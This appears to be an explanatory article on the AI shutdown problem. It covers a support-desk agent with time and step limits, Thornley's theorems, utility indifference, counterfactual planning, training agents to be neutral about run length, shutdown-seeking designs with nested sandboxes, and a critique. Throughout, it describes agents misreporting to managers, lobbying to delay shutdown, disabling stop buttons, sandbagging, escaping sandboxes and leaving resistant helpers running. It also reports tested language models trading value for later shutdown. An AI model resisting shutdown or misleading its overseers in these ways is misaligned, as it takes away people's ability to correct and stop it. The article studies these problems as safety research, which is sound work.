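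The scaffold blocks any bulk message after the second in a shift. Even if each brings in sixty tickets, the agent has 160 in total to answer. At five steps per ticket, that takes 800 steps, so a limit of 1,000 leaves some room for new customers.

Finally, the company adds a time limit. At 5:45 p.m. the scaffold stops giving the agent new tickets and prompts it for a handover. At 6 p.m. a program running under a separate account sends SIGTERM, and thirty seconds later it kills every process in the agent's control group. The agent's login to the ticket system expires at 6:05, in case it has left a job running elsewhere. The log records the shift as "out of time", not as a success.

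| What happens | Original desk | Redesigned desk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers every ticket | Ends when the queue is empty | Ends when the queue is empty |
| The agent replaces a leaked password | May never end | Ends when the queue is empty |
| The agent keeps trying to send bulk messages | May never end | Ends by 1,000 steps or just after 6 p.m. |
| The monitor loses its connection | Runs until someone repairs it | Pauses after three failed logins |
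| The agent's program freezes | Never ends | Ends just after 6 p.m. |

If shifts start at 9 a.m., the clock will cut off about 1% of shifts that are going well, as the earlier nine-hour deadline did. The handover limits the damage, but some customers will have to wait until morning. If the agent freezes at 10 a.m., the desk is idle for eight hours, so the company may also want a watchdog that alerts someone when the agent hasn't taken a step for ten minutes.

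A manager may want to extend the shift when tickets are still open at 6 p.m. If the manager can add an hour whenever this happens, and customers keep writing, the shift could last all night. If the manager can extend it only once, to 7 p.m., the shift still has a fixed limit.

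## Can an agent be made indifferent to a trigger it can reach?

The manager who can extend the support shift to 7 p.m. can presumably also end it early. The agent can influence both decisions, because the manager reads its reports. A separate account or an expiring login can't prevent this, and cutting off the reports would leave the manager with no idea what the agent is doing. A designer can instead try to change what the agent gains by influencing such a trigger.

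### Leave, prevent or cause

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an agent with a stop button that people may or may not press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards.

Suppose the manager will decide at noon whether to stop the support agent. If the agent reports honestly, the chance of a stop is 50%. The agent can lower it to 10% by hiding complaints or raise it to 90% by exaggerating them. The expected value of each choice depends on how much the agent values carrying on and stopping:

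| Value of carrying on | Value of stopping | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent hides the complaints, and it would do so even if it lost up to 2.4 points as a result. In the second row, it exaggerates them. The third row is the only one where it has nothing to gain from misleading the manager.

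Thornley's first theorem shows that this doesn't depend on the agent having a numerical score. It makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
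- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions will always try to prevent a button press if it prefers what follows when the button is not pressed, and will always try to cause a press if it prefers what follows one. The proof mostly combines the assumptions. An agent that thinks ahead treats each action as a gamble between a press and no press, so if it prefers the outcome without a press, preventing one gives it the best odds of that outcome.

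The third assumption looks the easiest to break, because a developer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough, because interference is a complicated concept and developers can't reliably predict how AI systems will behave.

### Why a tie is rare

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

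In Thornley's example, an agent has either a short run or a long one and discovers from zero to five facts in it. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent values a short run with three facts as much as a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

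Interfering with a button usually takes time or other resources, but the third theorem suggests that this often won't deter the agent. An agent with complete preferences and even a little patience will in some cases accept a worse result now to influence a later press, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful, so a designer can't simply remove it.

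### Compensating the agent for stopping

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, creates a tie artificially. When someone presses the button, the agent's program does the following:

1. It estimates how much the agent would have gained by carrying on.
2. It estimates how much the agent will gain by stopping.
3. It adds the difference to the agent's score.

In the first row of the table, the compensation of 6 makes stopping worth 10, the same as carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by misleading the manager. The compensation is fixed once the agent has received it, so it doesn't affect what the agent does after the press.

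The simulated car factory in Holtman's 2020 paper shows why the amount matters. Its agent earns 2 points for each petrol car it builds before people press the button and loses 2 for each one it builds afterwards. It earns 1 point for each electric car at any time. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of the sixth step.

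The agent lobbied for a delay. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2, the lobbying stopped. With a reward of 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a delay, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

Small errors in the compensation may be harmless, because the agent gives up one petrol car, or 2 points, each time it lobbies. In these runs, one round of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 steps. With a reward of 1, a delay of one step gains 10 points, so a round of lobbying gains about 6 points, well above the 2 it gives up. Ignoring discounting and the rounding of the press to whole steps, lobbying for a delay has no net benefit once the reward reaches about 1.67. If the agent were ten times as persuasive, the reward would have to be at least 1.97, so compensation must be more accurate for agents with more influence over people.

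People could set the compensation when they press the button, but the agent could then lobby them about the amount. Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea of having the agent calculate the compensation instead. The agent's estimates then have to be accurate, which is easy in Holtman's simulation because the agent can predict its small world perfectly.

An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses its stop button has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. It may also disable the button while pursuing something else, as the support agent did when it replaced the monitor's login. In 2015, Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for an agent with a stop button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its normal work. They proved that the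 designs they considered failed the requirement about other agents. Holtman's 2020 design meets all five in a mathematical model, but Holtman later found a case in which an agent that met them was still harder to correct than people would want.

### Planning as if the button did nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, leaves the agent's rewards alone and changes the model it plans with. It works in four steps:

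1. The agent learns from experience how its surroundings behave.
2. Its program uses this knowledge to build a planning model that is deliberately wrong in one respect: pressing the stop button has no effect on what the agent can do.
3. The program finds the best plan in that model.
4. The agent carries out the plan in the real world, where a press does stop it.

In the planning model, the support agent will earn 10 points whatever the manager decides. If hiding complaints takes effort worth half a point, the agent would earn only 9.5 by hiding them, so it reports honestly. In reality, the manager stops the agent half the time, and it earns 7 points on average.

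Holtman adds two automatic stops that are also missing from the planning model. One is a time limit, in case the people in charge can no longer press the button. The other halts the agent if the value it expects to achieve rises above a set level, which could mean the agent has suddenly become much more powerful.

Holtman argues that anyone who expects an intelligent agent to eventually realise that the button limits its real reward, and so remove it, is confusing two agents. Only the imagined agent in the planning model maximises the reward, and the button can't stop that agent. The real agent just copies the imagined agent's actions.

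The agent can still have indirect reasons to control the button. The simplest is a reward function that explicitly rewards it for stopping people from pressing the button. Holtman's less obvious example is an agent rewarded for making paperclips that considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The planning model predicts human behaviour realistically, so it may show that people give in more readily if they can't reach the stop button. The agent would then block the button to make its threat more effective, even though pressing the button wouldn't stop it in the model.

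This incentive disappears if the model predicts that people will always reach the button first. Otherwise, the agent is unsafe unless the plan's expected gain is large enough to trigger the automatic stop for sudden gains in power.

The agent can also damage the button for an unrelated reason, because it has learned something false about the world, or through a random action while exploring. Holtman accepts that no technique can reduce these risks to zero and recommends several independent safeguards.

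Planning with a false model also creates a practical problem. At 5:55 p.m., an agent that plans as if nothing can stop it may start a two-hour job, and it has no reason to save its work first. On the redesigned support desk, a separate shutdown routine would have to carry out the handover, and Holtman's design allows for one.

### Having no preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) avoids the second theorem by giving up completeness. The agent has preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a whole run, and no preferences between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

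Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from valuing them equally, because improving one of them doesn't create a preference. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A large enough change would settle the choice for a person, but no improvement to a long run can make Thornley's agent prefer it to a short one.

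With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that such an agent is neutral about when it stops, meaning that it won't give anything up to change the chances of different run lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is writing a legal brief and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. The brief would score 3 if the shutdown is early and 9 if it is late, for an average of 5.1. The agent could write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%. The time this takes would reduce the scores to 1 and 7, but the average would rise to 5.5.

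An agent that maximises its average score would write the script. A neutral agent wouldn't, because it compares only runs of the same length, and writing the script would score 1 instead of 3 at one length and 7 instead of 9 at the other. This holds whether the agent cares about legal briefs or only about paperclips. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a further safeguard in case developers fail to give an agent the goals they intended.

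Some philosophers worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be led through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free, and that it might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train such an agent, the researchers have it repeat the same task many times without seeing or remembering which run lengths it chose before. Its reward is its score as a share of the best possible score for the chosen length, reduced for each time it has already chosen that length. An agent that always picks the long run therefore gets less reward each time. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it doesn't remember its last choice, so its best strategy is to choose at random and then work as well as possible in the time available.

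Thornley et al. found in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that this worked for simple agents moving around small grids. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks to collect coins in grids where pressing a button gave them more time. On grids they hadn't seen, these agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of how evenly they chose between run lengths, where 1 is the maximum and ordinary agents scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 64–67% for ordinary agents, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from relying too much on the training grids.

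The researchers also fine-tuned four language models on questions that offered a choice of shutdown times. In October 2026 they announced that the order of the answers had partly caused some of their earlier results, and they replaced those results with new experiments. In questions like the one about the legal brief, a perfectly neutral model would never give something up to delay shutdown. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often the models did so.

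| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The last two columns cover questions where delaying shutdown raised the average score by at most 0.6 points. Training helped every model, but in the main test each of the four still gave something up for more time in at least about two-thirds of its answers.

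Two results suggest that the training did not simply make the models more random. Randomness would move their answers towards 50% but not below it, and two of the models fell slightly below 50% when the gain was small. In other questions, where changing the shutdown time improved the result for at least one run length and made neither worse, the models chose to change it 95–100% of the time.

These models only answered questions about hypothetical shutdowns. The researchers plan to test agents that work on real computer tasks, where a model would have to notice for itself that an action affects when it stops.

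A neutral agent could also create helpers that resist shutdown, if the helpers are useful however long the agent itself runs. The researchers reply that the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its helpers from people. But an agent on the support desk could leave a scheduled job running without hiding anything, so the company would still need the login that expires.

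*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from a different model. It treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person, and requires that the machine always have a better option than blocking a shutdown the person wants.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

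A designer could also make shutdown the agent's goal. Other researchers described such an agent in 2016, but Gunter and colleagues point out that it would shut down as soon as it could and so never do any work.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose putting obstacles between the agent and its shutdown button. For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the agent access in return for completing tasks. An agent that can't break the code has to complete the tasks to reach the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill on anyone else.

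Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human wellbeing. A shutdown goal also gives the agent less reason to keep checking its work the way Soares's broom did, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything. Any excessive precautions would have to come before the attempt. An agent might try to disempower people first if it thought they might prevent a second attempt. Goldstein and Robinson think a simple attempt would usually be more reliable, and people could always let the agent shut down.

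Training could still instil the wrong goal. An agent that learns to value pressing the button rather than shutting down might disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. One that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people making it permanent.

### Two nested sandboxes

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea further. The AI's main goal is to shut down, and if it can't, its second goal is to help people. It runs inside two sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to keep it from reaching other systems:

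- The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability its developers consider dangerous would let the AI out.
- Just outside it, but still inside the outer sandbox, is a simple and reliable shutdown button.
- The outer sandbox is as hard to escape from as the developers can make it.

The AI communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. If developers worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles that test how well the AI understands other minds, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

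An AI that wants to shut down has no reason to hide a dangerous ability, whereas another model could underperform on a capability test to avoid a pause. The design also doesn't rely on people to notice the danger and stop a system they find useful. Conitzer nevertheless raises several objections.

The AI might do harm while preparing to shut down. It could launch other powerful AIs to make sure its shutdown had worked, or make major changes to the world so that its plan couldn't fail. Under some theories of rational choice, it might first help similar AIs to shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. Developers can tell the AI to shut down quickly and without side effects, but they may not be able to define this precisely. They also have to specify that it should shut down by pressing the button, because it could also shut down by destroying the world.

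Another danger is that the inner sandbox might hold for years while people come to rely on the AI, perhaps for their survival, and then the AI finds a way out and shuts down when they most need it. Restarting an older model might not help if the way out came from a widely publicised discovery, because the older model could use it too. This differs from the problem of an agent that makes itself indispensable, where people would lose too much by stopping it. To avoid a late shutdown, Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

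The AI may also waste time trying to escape. Conitzer expects that developers can make it give up after a short attempt, but this depends on how much the AI values shutdown. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that escape is possible and, if so, that each minute of trying has a 50% chance of success. If shutdown is worth 1,000 minutes of useful work, the first minute of trying is worth five minutes of work and the fourth about 0.6, so the AI gives up after three. If shutdown has absolute priority, even a tiny chance of escape outweighs any amount of work, and the AI may never start helping.

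Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI. If they did this repeatedly, they would eventually be running an AI with the abilities that the sandbox was meant to detect. Competition between companies would make this more tempting.

Conitzer sketches a proof that the design would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs strong assumptions. Every dangerous AI must have a weaker predecessor that can already escape the inner sandbox, and developers must test such a predecessor first. That predecessor must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems, which no sandbox can force them to do.

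### Are these designs worth their cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't establish how hard it would be to shut down an AI about to cause a catastrophe. In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to stop. A request could change what the agent expects to happen if it carries on, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it ignores the request.

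Suppose the support agent values carrying on at 10 and stopping at 4, but the manager's request makes it think there is a 10% chance that carrying on will lead to a disaster worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent prefers to stop. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to bring about the stop.

This depends on how seriously the agent takes the request. With these numbers, it prefers to stop only if it thinks the chance of a disaster is above about 5.5%. If the manager is closing the desk for a staff meeting, the agent has no reason to expect a disaster. An agent that wants to respect the manager's wishes might stop anyway, but that would break Thornley's third assumption, because the agent would care about interfering with the button after a request.

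Thorstad accepts that developers may not be able to make an agent do what people want in every case. But Thorstad considers it a much stronger claim that the agent would care so little about people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad says that anyone who uses the theorem to argue for that risk has to defend this claim separately. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models that other researchers retested.

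If resistance is less likely than the theorem suggests, the performance lost by preventing it matters more. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button to get three more steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5.

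Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that it differs from a measure based on the total score, but they think such a measure would reward agents for preferring longer runs, and that those agents are liable to resist shutdown.

In deployment, an agent can rarely choose its run length with certainty, so a neutral agent wouldn't simply pick one at random. It would still refuse to give up points for more time. In the legal brief example, this refusal lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.1. But if a late brief were worth 90 instead of 9, and the script still took off two points, the neutral agent would average about 33 instead of the 66 it could have had.

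A designer can't remove this drawback without also weakening the protection, because a legitimate request for more time and an attempt to avoid shutdown can both involve spending effort to get a longer run. On the support desk, a neutral agent wouldn't spend effort asking the manager for another hour, even if the manager would gladly agree. The company can partly make up for this by having the scaffold send the manager the number of open tickets at 5:45 p.m., so that an extension doesn't depend on the agent asking for it.
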